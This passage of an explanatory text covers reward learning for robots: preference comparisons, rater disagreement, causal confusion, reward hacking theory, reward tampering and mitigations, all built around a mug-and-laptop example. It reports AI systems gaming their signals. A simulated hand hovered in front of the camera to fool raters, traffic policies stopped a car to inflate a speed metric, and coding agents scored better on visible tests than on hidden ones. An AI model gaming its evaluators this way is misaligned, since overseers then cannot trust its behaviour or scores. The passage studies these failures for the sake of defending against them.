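The robot has to keep asking people for judgments as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the judgments at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the trained player sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

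### How much one choice tells the robot

Suppose again that the robot considers laptop penalties of 0 and 20 equally likely. If the owner chooses path B over path A, the robot's belief that the penalty is 20 rises from 0.5 to 0.89, about as much as it did after a demonstration of path B.

A comparison can never provide more than one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls this an important limitation and proposes that the robot ask the question from which it expects to learn the most. The three attempts with the mug allow three questions:

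| Question | Chance of the first answer if the penalty is 0 | Chance if it is 20 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0 bits |
| B or A? | 0.119 | almost 1 | 0.73 bits |
| C or A? | 0.002 | almost 1 | 0.99 bits |

The best question is whether the owner would rather have the mug carried over the laptop or left where it is. Asking whether the owner prefers path B to no delivery wastes time, because the answer doesn't depend on the laptop.

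Christiano and colleagues used a rougher rule. They trained three reward models and asked for comparisons of the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

More feedback can make a robot perform worse if the robot doesn't account for a feature that people care about. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a test with 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and then ten comparisons. When the robot accounted for only two of the three features that mattered, its performance fell as it received more comparisons, because it interpreted them in terms of those two features.

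### The hand in front of the camera

Suppose the camera above the desk crops out the laptop. A rater sees one delivery that takes 4 seconds and another that takes 6, and picks the faster one, path A. According to the formula, someone with a penalty of 20 would pick A about 1.5 times in 100 million. The probability the robot assigns to that penalty therefore falls from 0.5 to about 2 in 100 million. Raters who can see the whole desk would have to choose B nine times to bring it back above 0.5.

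Christiano and colleagues modify the formula by assuming that raters answer at random one time in ten. A single choice of A then lowers the belief only to 0.056, and two choices of B are enough to restore it. This protects the robot against slips, such as a rater pressing the wrong button. But everyone who watches the cropped video is likely to pick A, and three such choices lower the belief to about 2 in 10,000.

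OpenAI reports a similar case with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the raters, and the reward model learned from their choices to reward the behaviour. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

The formula treats a choice as a judgment about two trajectories, but raters judge videos of them. If a real grasp and a hovering hand look the same on video, no number of judgments from that camera will distinguish them. The cropped laptop would be an accident of camera placement, but the hand hovers there because training reinforces whatever raters approve of, and hovering in front of an object is easier than picking it up.

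White lines only help raters judge depth. They wouldn't have shown the raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* whether the assistive arm was touching its patient. A second camera or a display of contact forces would help, but someone first has to suspect that the raters are missing something.

### Raters who disagree

Even raters with a perfect view may want different things. The two raters in the same comparison of reward design methods agreed much less on whether a robot looked natural than on whether it had completed its task. In Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that training on human judgments often worked only as well as training on 40 per cent fewer judgments generated from the game's true score. They list disagreement between contractors, mistakes and the contractors' uneven pace of work as possible causes.

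When raters disagree, the reward model still learns a single penalty. Suppose ten people compare paths A and B, and seven pick B. The loss is smallest when the model predicts B with probability 0.7, which requires B's return to be 0.85 higher than A's. Without a laptop penalty, A's return is 2 higher than B's, so the model learns a penalty of 2.85. Perhaps seven of the raters would put the penalty at 20 and three don't care about the laptop at all, so none of them would choose 2.85. With this penalty, the arm goes around the laptop on a clear desk, but when the pile of books makes the detour 10 seconds long, it goes over the laptop again, though seven of the ten raters would still want it to go around.

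The size of the penalty here comes from the share of the votes, so the formula cannot distinguish a group divided about the laptop from a single person who finds the two paths nearly equal.

### Judging the moment instead of the total

The loss also assumes that raters add up the reward over the whole clip, which people may not do. Most of the experts who wrote rewards for Booth and colleagues judged each state by itself, and few mentioned that rewards add up.

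Enduro is a racing game in which players score by passing other cars. Raters in the study by Christiano and colleagues similarly tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, whether or not the score had gone up yet. In this case it helped, because progress is a useful hint for a beginner. The resulting players did better than those trained by the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score.

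The formula can also lead to a bad reward model. Suppose one clip begins with the mug over the laptop and ends with it clear of the laptop, and another shows the reverse. The mug spends one second over the laptop in both, so the total rewards are equal and the formula predicts that people will pick each clip half the time. Most people would probably pick the one that ends with the mug clear. To fit their choices, the reward model has to give a higher reward for leaving the laptop than for approaching it, but these choices determine only the difference between the two rewards. The model could give 1 for leaving and −1 for approaching, which cancel out, but it could also give 2 and 0, and then the arm would earn reward by swinging the mug back and forth over the laptop.

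Short clips add to the difficulty because they may show different stages of a task, such as one arm lifting the mug and another putting it down. Longer clips give more context but take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more from each longer clip but less from each frame.

### Large cubes and red cubes

A reward model can also predict every choice correctly by relying on features that merely accompany the preferred attempts, a problem researchers call causal confusion. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tien and colleagues (2023) for the finding that reward models often rely on such features.

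Their own test uses a simulated table with a large cube and a small one, where the robot should always handle the large one. In the training data for each task, the large cube always had the same colour, for example red for picking up and blue for pushing. Colour therefore predicted the preferred attempt just as well as size. The researchers then swapped the colours and counted how often the reward model still scored the right attempt higher. These are the results for models that saw camera images, where 0.5 is guessing:

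| Reward model | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per task, choices only | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| One for all four tasks, choices only | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| One for all four tasks, with reasons | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The model for pulling scored a perfect 1.00 before the swap but chose the wrong cube in 19 of 20 pairs afterwards, so it had learned almost nothing but colour. Training one model on all four tasks helps because the large cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two.

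The last row adds a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns this sentence into a direction in the space of numbers that the reward model uses to represent attempts. The program then splits the representation φ of each attempt τ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ(τ) = φ∥(τ) + φ⊥(τ)

The reward splits in the same way. Training pushes the first part to explain the choice on its own and the remainder to be equal for both attempts. If colour ends up in the remainder, it can no longer explain why one attempt won. A simpler method, which used the same reasons as an extra label to predict, helped less, with 0.81 for picking up and 0.83 for pulling.

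Raters wouldn't have to explain every choice. In a version of the test where the models received object positions instead of images, accuracy on the swapped pick-up task was 0.54 without reasons and 0.78 when a quarter of the choices came with a reason.

However, a program generated all the choices and reasons, and with the cubes the reasons were always correct. Accuracy also rose only modestly, from 0.55 to 0.66, on a task that the model had not trained on. People's reasons depend on what they can see. A rater whose screen crops out the laptop would say that path A is better "because it is faster", and the method would teach the reward model that speed alone explains the choice.

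### One question for each quality

Raters who give a single overall judgment must weigh different qualities against each other. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving toast to a plate. In one attempt it uses its fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Raters find it hard to say which attempt is better, so their answers are noisy.

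In this method, raters watch two complete attempts, name in their own words the qualities that matter, and pick a winner on each quality. In the mug example, the owner could say that A wins on speed and B on care for the laptop, without deciding how to weigh one against the other. For the toast task, raters made 1,477 judgments on 295 pairs, using 41 labels. Each judgment also took less time than an overall verdict, because raters watched each pair of videos only once to give about five answers.

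A single reward model learns from all of this data. It takes a label as text and returns a score for that quality, and it is trained with the loss above, summed over the labels. The policy then learns to imitate recorded attempts, with their scores as an input, so it learns how attempts with high and low scores on each quality differ. When the robot is in use, people give the policy the scores they want.

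Torne and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that put a cube in a bowl, folded shorts, plated toast and set a table, with 20 trials per method on each task. Their method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average. In simulation, the robot put two objects into the correct containers in 84 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 per cent after training on the same number of overall verdicts, a difference within the margin of error. The advantage was clearer in a simulated task where the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand one of two pegs. The demonstrations were fast for the left-hand peg and slow for the right-hand one, and only the method with separate qualities put the nut on the right-hand peg at high speed.

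Some of the gain comes from the training method. When the researchers averaged the scores for all qualities into one number and trained the policy with a common method that gives better attempts more weight, success in the container task was only 18 per cent. The difficulty of choosing weights also remains, since someone has to decide which scores to ask for. The policy accepts only a fixed list of qualities, and if the recordings contain no delivery that is both fast and careful, the owner may still have to choose between the two.

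Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, also split the question, but their rater is a language model, GPT-5 mini. It reads the recorded states of a simulated four-legged robot and says which of two attempts is better at keeping the commanded speed, at staying stable and at moving smoothly. They checked its answers on 100 pairs against a reward function written by an expert:

| Way of asking | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
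|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one verdict | 63% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three verdicts | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, asked several times | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Each column uses a different part of the expert's reward as its reference, so the overall figure isn't strictly comparable with the others. Separate prompts and repeated questions clearly helped in the speed and stability columns. Robots trained on these judgments followed the commanded speed about as well as robots trained on the expert's reward, and better on some terrain.

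Chen and colleagues combine the three scores into one reward by adding them with weights of 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness. On stairs and among obstacles, they raise the smoothness weight to 0.25. They found that performance doesn't depend much on the exact values as long as the more important qualities get larger weights.

They also reward the robot for the change in its score at each step instead of the score itself, which made a large difference to learning. The best policy stays the same as long as attempts don't end early, because with a discount factor γ, the discounted changes add up to (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the scores, minus the score of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

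### Ratings and other kinds of feedback

A rating is a number for a single attempt. The program trains the reward model so that its summed reward for the attempt is as close as possible to the rating, usually by minimising the squared difference. If the owner rates B at 9, C at 5 and A at 1, the robot learns that path A is worse than leaving the mug alone, and roughly by how much, which it couldn't learn from a comparison of A with B.

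The drawback of ratings is that people use scales inconsistently. One rater may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and the same person may become stricter over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found them much easier for people to give consistently. In their simulated robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better than scores when a program supplied both without errors. They attributed this to rewards that varied widely in size, which makes exact scores hard to predict.

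More recent experiments are kinder to the alternatives. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, most of them walking robots and driving tasks:

- ratings from 1 to 10;
- comparisons;
- demonstrations;
- corrections, which pair an attempt with an improved version;
- descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar states and actions;
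- comparisons between two such groups.

Other types of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons of groups generally did best, though demonstrations did better on a simulated swimmer. When the researchers added noise to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. But agreement with the true reward predicted the robot's performance poorly. A simulated humanoid came close to expert level with a learned reward that matched the true one badly.

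A program generated all this feedback from the true reward, which favours some types of it. To produce a description, the program averaged the true reward over a group of states, while a person would have to estimate that average. The simulated ratings came from a fixed scale, so they avoided the main difficulty people have with ratings, which is keeping their scale consistent. The experiment shows that learning algorithms can use all six types, but the ranking could be quite different with human raters.

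### Following one person's wishes

When people disagree, a robot could follow the wishes of the person it is working for instead of an average. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 312 simulated tasks that measures how well robots do this. The robot receives the preference in words, together with the task, and can learn it from demonstrations, so nobody compares clips. In one example, similar to the mug problem, the robot has to put a mug on a table while avoiding a particular area.

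The benchmark scores task success and preference satisfaction separately. A program grades how well each attempt met the preference as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and failed tasks always get 0. Li and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models, and the table shows results for the best one, π0.5. Motion preferences concern the path or speed, and skill preferences concern how the robot does a step, such as holding a mug by its handle.

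| Test | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No training on preferences, motion preferences | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| No training on preferences, skill preferences | 100% | 25.0% |
| Trained on demonstrations, all types | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Same training, unfamiliar layouts | 37.5% | 28.4% |

Without special training, the model did the task but mostly ignored the preference. Demonstrations taught it to follow preferences in familiar scenes, but it lost much of this ability when the objects were arranged differently. Training on more varied layouts helped more than adding demonstrations in the same layouts.

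Combining preferences was harder. After learning two separately, the model satisfied both at once in 25 per cent of attempts. When a preference conflicted with the task itself, the model completed the task in 33 per cent of attempts, followed the preference in 29 per cent, and did neither in the rest. In such cases the benchmark ranks the task above the preference, and it doesn't test whether a robot would notice the conflict or ask what to do.

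Li and colleagues included only preferences that people can put into words and a program can check. The mug's owner could put theirs into words only after thinking of the laptop.

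## Why small errors in the signal grow when a robot optimises it

Written rewards, goal tests and reward models learned from people all contain errors. If a robot chose its movements at random, an error that affected one attempt in a thousand would rarely matter. But training makes high-scoring attempts more common, including those that score high because of an error, so behaviour that was rare before training can become normal for the robot.

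Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour and found that the damage from an error depends on how engineers use the score. If they only use it to choose among attempts by a robot that was not trained on it, the errors tend to average out. If the robot trains on the score, training pushes it towards behaviour that the score overrates, and one small region of such behaviour is enough to spoil the result. The robot then gets a high score while failing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

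### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which ranks behaviour the way the people responsible would, with a proxy, the reward the robot trains on. J(π) is the expected return of policy π. The two rewards are hackable if the robot has two policies, π and π′, for which

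J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Suppose the arm has only three policies, which always produce path A, path B or no movement (C). The owner's values are the true reward, and each proxy differs from them only in its laptop penalty:

| Laptop penalty | A | B | C | Hackable? |
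|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the owner's) | −14 | 4 | 0 | – |
| None | 6 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | No |
| 7 | −1 | 4 | 0 | No |

A proxy with a penalty of 3 is hackable even though path B scores highest, because an arm that switches from standing still to path A raises its score from 0 to 3. Skalse and colleagues count such cases as hackable because learning algorithms often stop before they find the best policy. With a penalty of 6, the proxy scores A and C equally, while the owner prefers C. This tie doesn't make the proxy hackable, because switching from C to A doesn't raise the score.

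Leaving something out of a proxy can be harmless too. In another of their examples, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

### Why unhackable proxies are rare

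Real robots have far more than three policies. Suppose the arm can also choose its route at random, and one policy takes path B in 30 per cent of attempts and path A in the other 70. With a laptop penalty of 7, this policy scores 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, which is more than standing still, but it is worth −8.6 to the owner. Even a penalty of 19 is hackable, because a policy that takes path B 77 per cent of the time scores 0.09 but is worth −0.14. With the other weights unchanged, only a penalty of exactly 20 rules out every such policy.

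Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the robot's possible policies include every small variation on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all of them exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return. This is because expected return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If these frequencies are the coordinates of a point representing the policy, each reward function's return rises fastest in one direction. When the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Limiting the robot to policies that score nearly as well as the best one doesn't help, because that set also includes every small variation on some policy.

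Skalse and colleagues found that every finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy, like the penalty of 6 in the table, that isn't just a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had missed, that the policies' points must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on one line, so a proxy that distinguishes between two policies must either agree with the true reward or reverse it.

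The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats a loss of 0.14 like a loss of 14. It also counts policies with a low score and a very good outcome, which matter less because training is unlikely to find them. So the theorem rules out a guarantee of safety for almost any imperfect proxy, but it doesn't show whether a robot will exploit the proxy or how much damage that would do.

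### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted the errors in proxies into three kinds. Any source of ground truth can contain all of them, but the mug example has a typical case for each source:

- **Wrong weights** in an expert's reward function. The proxy covers the right things in the wrong proportions, such as a laptop penalty of 3 where the owner's is 20.
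- **Wrong concept** in human feedback. The proxy uses a different measure for the same idea. The owner wants a careful delivery, but the raters reward one that looks careful on video, much as OpenAI's raters approved of a hand that only appeared to grasp.
- **Wrong scope** in a defined goal. The proxy measures the right thing only in some places or at some times. The owner cares about the whole desk throughout the delivery, but the goal test checks only the mark at the end.

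Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments and trained policies on each. They varied how capable the policies were, mainly by making the neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. In some environments they also varied the training time, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. "Sudden" in the table means the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size.

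| Environment | Error in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic rules | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic rules | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
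| Atari river game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari river game | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the third row, the policy controls a car joining a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Average speed went up because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car never arrived. Testing only the small networks would not have revealed this problem.

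In most cases the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated across attempts, even for policies that hacked the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted policy. Each detector they reported did little better than guessing, or worse than guessing, on at least one task.

The insulin result depends on whose interests define the true reward. The larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed these roles in an insulin simulator, with health as the true reward and a proxy that favours cheap treatment.

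These experiments are several years old, and more capable systems don't always hack more. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write software, compared their scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and the gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues trained each network only on the faulty proxy, so extra capacity went into raising that score, while a strong language model can often infer from a specification what its writer wanted. A robot policy trained from scratch on one reward is more like the networks in the older experiments.

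### A low test error and a bad policy

Engineers usually check a learned reward model by measuring its average error on recorded attempts. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, where regret is how far the trained policy's true return falls short of the best possible. They also proved that, for any fixed error, there are realistic datasets for which a model with that error can still lead to high regret.

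A small calculation shows how the two results fit together. Suppose the reward model's test data are 1,000 attempts by the untrained arm: 600 of path B, 399 in which the arm doesn't move, and one of path A. The model gives path A a 6 instead of −14 and scores every other attempt correctly, so its average error is only 20 / 1,000 = 0.02. The arm then trains on the model and takes path A, which is worth 18 less to the owner than path B.

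A lower average error would have prevented this. The arm picks path A only if the model misjudges the gap between A and B by at least 18 points. Path A is the rarest attempt in the data, at one in 1,000, so such a mistake adds at least 18 / 1,000 = 0.018 to the average error, and the arm picks path B whenever the error is below that. But if only one attempt in 10,000 passes over the laptop, the error has to be below 0.0018. However low engineers set the error limit, path A can be rare enough for the mistake to fit within it. Such data are realistic, because people steering an arm carefully will hardly ever carry a mug over a laptop.

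Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The reweighting rule that Luo and colleagues used to predict wrong-drawer failures shows why. With its temperature at 1 and the scores above, path A grows only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent of attempts and the arm's average worth rises from 2.4 to 3.7, so the penalty works here. But if the model gives path A a score of 12, the model's test error is still only 0.026, while path A grows to 83 per cent of attempts and the average worth falls to about −11.

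### Signals the robot can corrupt

A robot can also create errors by interfering with the equipment that produces the signal, which researchers call reward tampering. For example, if a scale under the mark detects the mug, the arm can press on the scale without placing the mug there. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a true reward could in principle penalise it.

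In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built three simulated tasks with such weaknesses. A four-legged walker gets a large bonus when it moves fast and hits the ground hard, which imitates motion sensors that overload and report too much speed. A running robot gets a large bonus when its front end drops close to the ground at high speed, where an optical speed sensor would fail. A small arm gets 50 points for keeping its tip in a particular spot for 15 steps, as if it were holding down a hidden button.

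Their method checks new experience before the robot learns from it:

1. The robot first learns from data without any tampering. It trains a reward model and a value function, which estimates future return.
2. When a new step brings a reward that differs clearly from the reward model's prediction, the program makes two copies of the robot's networks. It trains one with the new step and one without.
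3. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with the reward model and value function the robot has now.
4. If the copy that learned from the new step scores lower, the program discards the step and restarts the attempt.

Suppose the arm accidentally presses on the scale and gets the reward for a delivery it didn't make. The copy of the policy trained on this step learns to press the scale. That policy is worse when judged by what the robot learned from real deliveries, so the step never enters the training data.

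On these three robot tasks and four small grid worlds, learners without the check pursued the false rewards. Learners with the check did about as well as learners trained on the true reward. The clean data for the robot tasks came from random movements, which almost never trigger the faults. The check made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

A simpler method did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues trained a reward model on the clean data, froze it, and let the robot learn from its predictions without the check. The method matched the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a grid world where taking a shortcut was punished only while a supervisor was present, although the true reward always penalised it. In most tests the check also ran the two policies in the real simulator, so using it on a physical robot would require a good model of the robot's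 surroundings. If the clean data already contain a bad incentive, such as a badly chosen bonus for progress, the reward model learns it and the check does not detect it.

### When the error is in the robot's model of the world

Even with a perfect reward, a robot can go wrong in the same way if it practises in a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the results of its actions. If the model was trained on slow deliveries, for example, it may underestimate how often a mug slips out of the gripper at high speed, and the arm will learn to move too fast.

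*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a world model as exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower one in reality. This matches the definition of a hackable proxy reward, except that the error is in the world model instead of the reward. The paper proves that once the possible policies include every small variation on some policy, an imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the possible policies correctly or gives them all the same return. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about rewards is a special case of this result. For finite lists of policies, however, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable model.

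The paper also has a more forgiving version, which ignores disagreements up to a size ε. It then calculates how far ahead a robot can safely plan. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most δ, the longest safe horizon is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon H is 1 / (1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count in the discounted return. If δ is 0.01 and ε is 1, the most reward one step can bring, H is 11 steps. An arm that acts ten times a second could then plan about one second ahead, but path B takes six seconds. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises H to about 33 steps. These values of H are for the worst case over all models with that much error, so a particular model may be safe over a much longer horizon.

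### Keeping the robot close to known behaviour

The most direct reply is to limit how far training can change the robot. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy with acceptable behaviour, such as a model of ordinary human driving. In their definition, a proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when training on it gives a worse true return than the base policy had. They proved that

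true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here *r* is the correlation, and σ is the standard deviation of each reward, both measured on the base policy. χ² measures how much more often the new policy visits states and takes actions that are rare under the base policy, and it grows very quickly as the new policy does so more often.

We can apply the bound to the mug example with a score of 12 for path A if we treat each attempt as a single choice. The correlation is 0.92. For an arm that always takes path B, χ² is 0.67, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 1.0 over the untrained arm, compared with an actual gain of 1.6. For the arm that takes path A 83 per cent of the time, χ² is 689 and the bound is far below zero. An arm trained to maximise its score minus this penalty would avoid path A, although the more common penalty, which grows more slowly, allowed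 it.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that an insulin controller can choose nearly the same dose as the base policy at every moment and still produce very different blood sugar levels, because the small differences add up. Their penalty therefore compares the states the two policies reach as well as their actions. The table shows true rewards on versions of three environments from Pan and colleagues, where higher (less negative) is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

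| Training | Traffic | Pandemic rules | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy only | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, close to base in actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, close to base in states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

These results are for the best penalty strength, which an engineer could identify this way only by knowing the true reward. The theory suggests a strength, but it depends on *r*, which also requires the true reward.

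The penalty also holds back improvements that move away from the base policy, as the pandemic column shows. For each of ten training runs in their four grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues looked for any penalty strength that would rank the best policy above both the safe starting policy and the hacking one. In one world no strength worked in any run, and in two others some strength worked in at most 60 per cent of runs. They compared finished policies instead of training new ones with the penalty, so they tested only the objective, not the whole method.

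### Correcting the signal during training

Engineers can also update the signal as the robot's behaviour changes, and Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting judgments for this reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies the idea to rewards written by experts, keeping the expert's reward and learning a correction to add to it. In each round, the robot trains on the corrected reward, and a person compares its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as a simple scripted one.

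If the expert left the laptop out of the reward, the arm takes path A, the script takes path B, and the person picks B. The learned correction can match this choice by raising B's score or lowering A's. Training favours lowering A's, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that score some behaviour too highly. It also discourages changes to attempts that the expert's reward ranked correctly. On Pan and colleagues' benchmark, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A program generated those comparisons from the true reward, so they had none of the blind spots that human raters share.

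When new judgments are too expensive, engineers can reuse old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to examples that the current policy has become more likely to produce. This improved language models' summaries and chatbot answers. In the mug example, the single recorded attempt on path A would count about 830 times as much once the arm took that path 83 per cent of the time. If the data contained no attempt on path A, reweighting could not help.

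Each correction also changes what the robot can exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a cycle in which a policy exploits an evaluator, people repair the evaluator, and further training adapts to the repair. Engineers therefore need to detect when the signal has stopped working. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training, using both the training reward and a panel of judges not used in training, then dividing the panel's gain by the training reward's gain. If the training score rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the panel's from 0.3 to 0.4, the ratio is 0.2, meaning that only a fifth of the improvement appears in the panel's score. When they wrote their survey, they knew of no controlled measurement of how far a robot can optimise a learned score before the score stops tracking the task. The wrong-drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues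 have since partly answered this question for two short tasks.

### Training on several possible rewards

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a whole set of proxies that all correlate well enough with the true reward, instead of against one signal. In the mug example, the data contain only one attempt like path A, so they can't show whether path A is worth 12 or −14. An arm that plans for the worse case takes path B.

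This depends on which rewards the set includes. If the set is too wide, the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, as it can with inverse reward design, and if it is too narrow, all its rewards can share the same mistake. Some researchers train several reward models and average them, which reduces errors that only one model makes. But if all the models learned from raters who watched video with the laptop cropped out, they will all give path A a high score, and so will their average.

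## Robots that use several sources at once

Several reward models trained on the same cropped video can learn the same mistake, and a different kind of signal can catch it. For example, a person steering the arm at the desk can see the laptop that was cropped out of the video. Engineers also combine signals because each kind makes up for a weakness in another. A success test gives an untrained arm almost nothing to learn from, while demonstrations get the arm started but include the demonstrator's clumsy movements.

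When a robot learns from several sources, some define its objective and others only help it learn. A source defines the objective if an error in it would leave the robot with the wrong behaviour however long it practised. An error in one of the other sources would only make the robot take longer to learn the right behaviour.

### One demonstration, then questions

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, present DemPref, a system for people who can neither write a good reward function nor steer a robot well. They describe two hand-written rewards that went wrong. A simulated car rewarded for keeping up a high speed on a highway learned to spin in circles, and a simulated robot meant to slide a block across a table slid the whole table instead.

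DemPref learns the weights of a reward function in four steps:

1. A person steers the robot through the task, usually once.
2. The program uses the Boltzmann formula to work out how probable each set of weights is, given the demonstration.
3. It generates two new trajectories whose comparison should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible, and the person picks one.
4. It updates the probabilities and returns to step 3.

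In the mug example, the robot starts with even odds that the laptop penalty is 20 rather than 0. The owner's demonstration of path B is about 8.3 times as likely if the penalty is 20, which raises the robot's belief in that penalty to 0.89. If the owner then picks B over A, that choice is about 8.4 times as likely if the penalty is 20. The odds are now 8.3 × 8.4, or about 69 to 1, and the belief is 0.986.

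Both sources define the objective here, because the robot maximises whatever reward fits them best, but they don't need to count equally. In later experiments in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) set the rationality parameter β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, so a few comparisons could outweigh a poor demonstration.

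In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and 10 questions taught the robot the reward as accurately as 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration. More demonstrations didn't always help. With a simulated arm, three demonstrations led to worse results than one, probably because it is hard to give good demonstrations with a robot arm.

Fifteen people trained a physical robot to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used two methods, one with five demonstrations and the other, DemPref, with one demonstration followed by 15 questions. Significantly more people preferred the robot trained with DemPref. Many of the robots that learned only from demonstrations never reached for the goal. They had learned too large a penalty for approaching the block, which stood closer to the robot in one of the tests than it had in training. People didn't find DemPref easier to use,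 partly because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

DemPref also relies on a list of features written in advance. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* combines three kinds of feedback without assuming such a list.

### A blind spot that both sources share

Multiplying the evidence is valid only if each piece depends on nothing but the person's reward. Suppose the owner steers the arm from another room, watching through the camera that crops out the laptop. The owner demonstrates path A because it looks fastest, then picks A over B in clips from the same camera.

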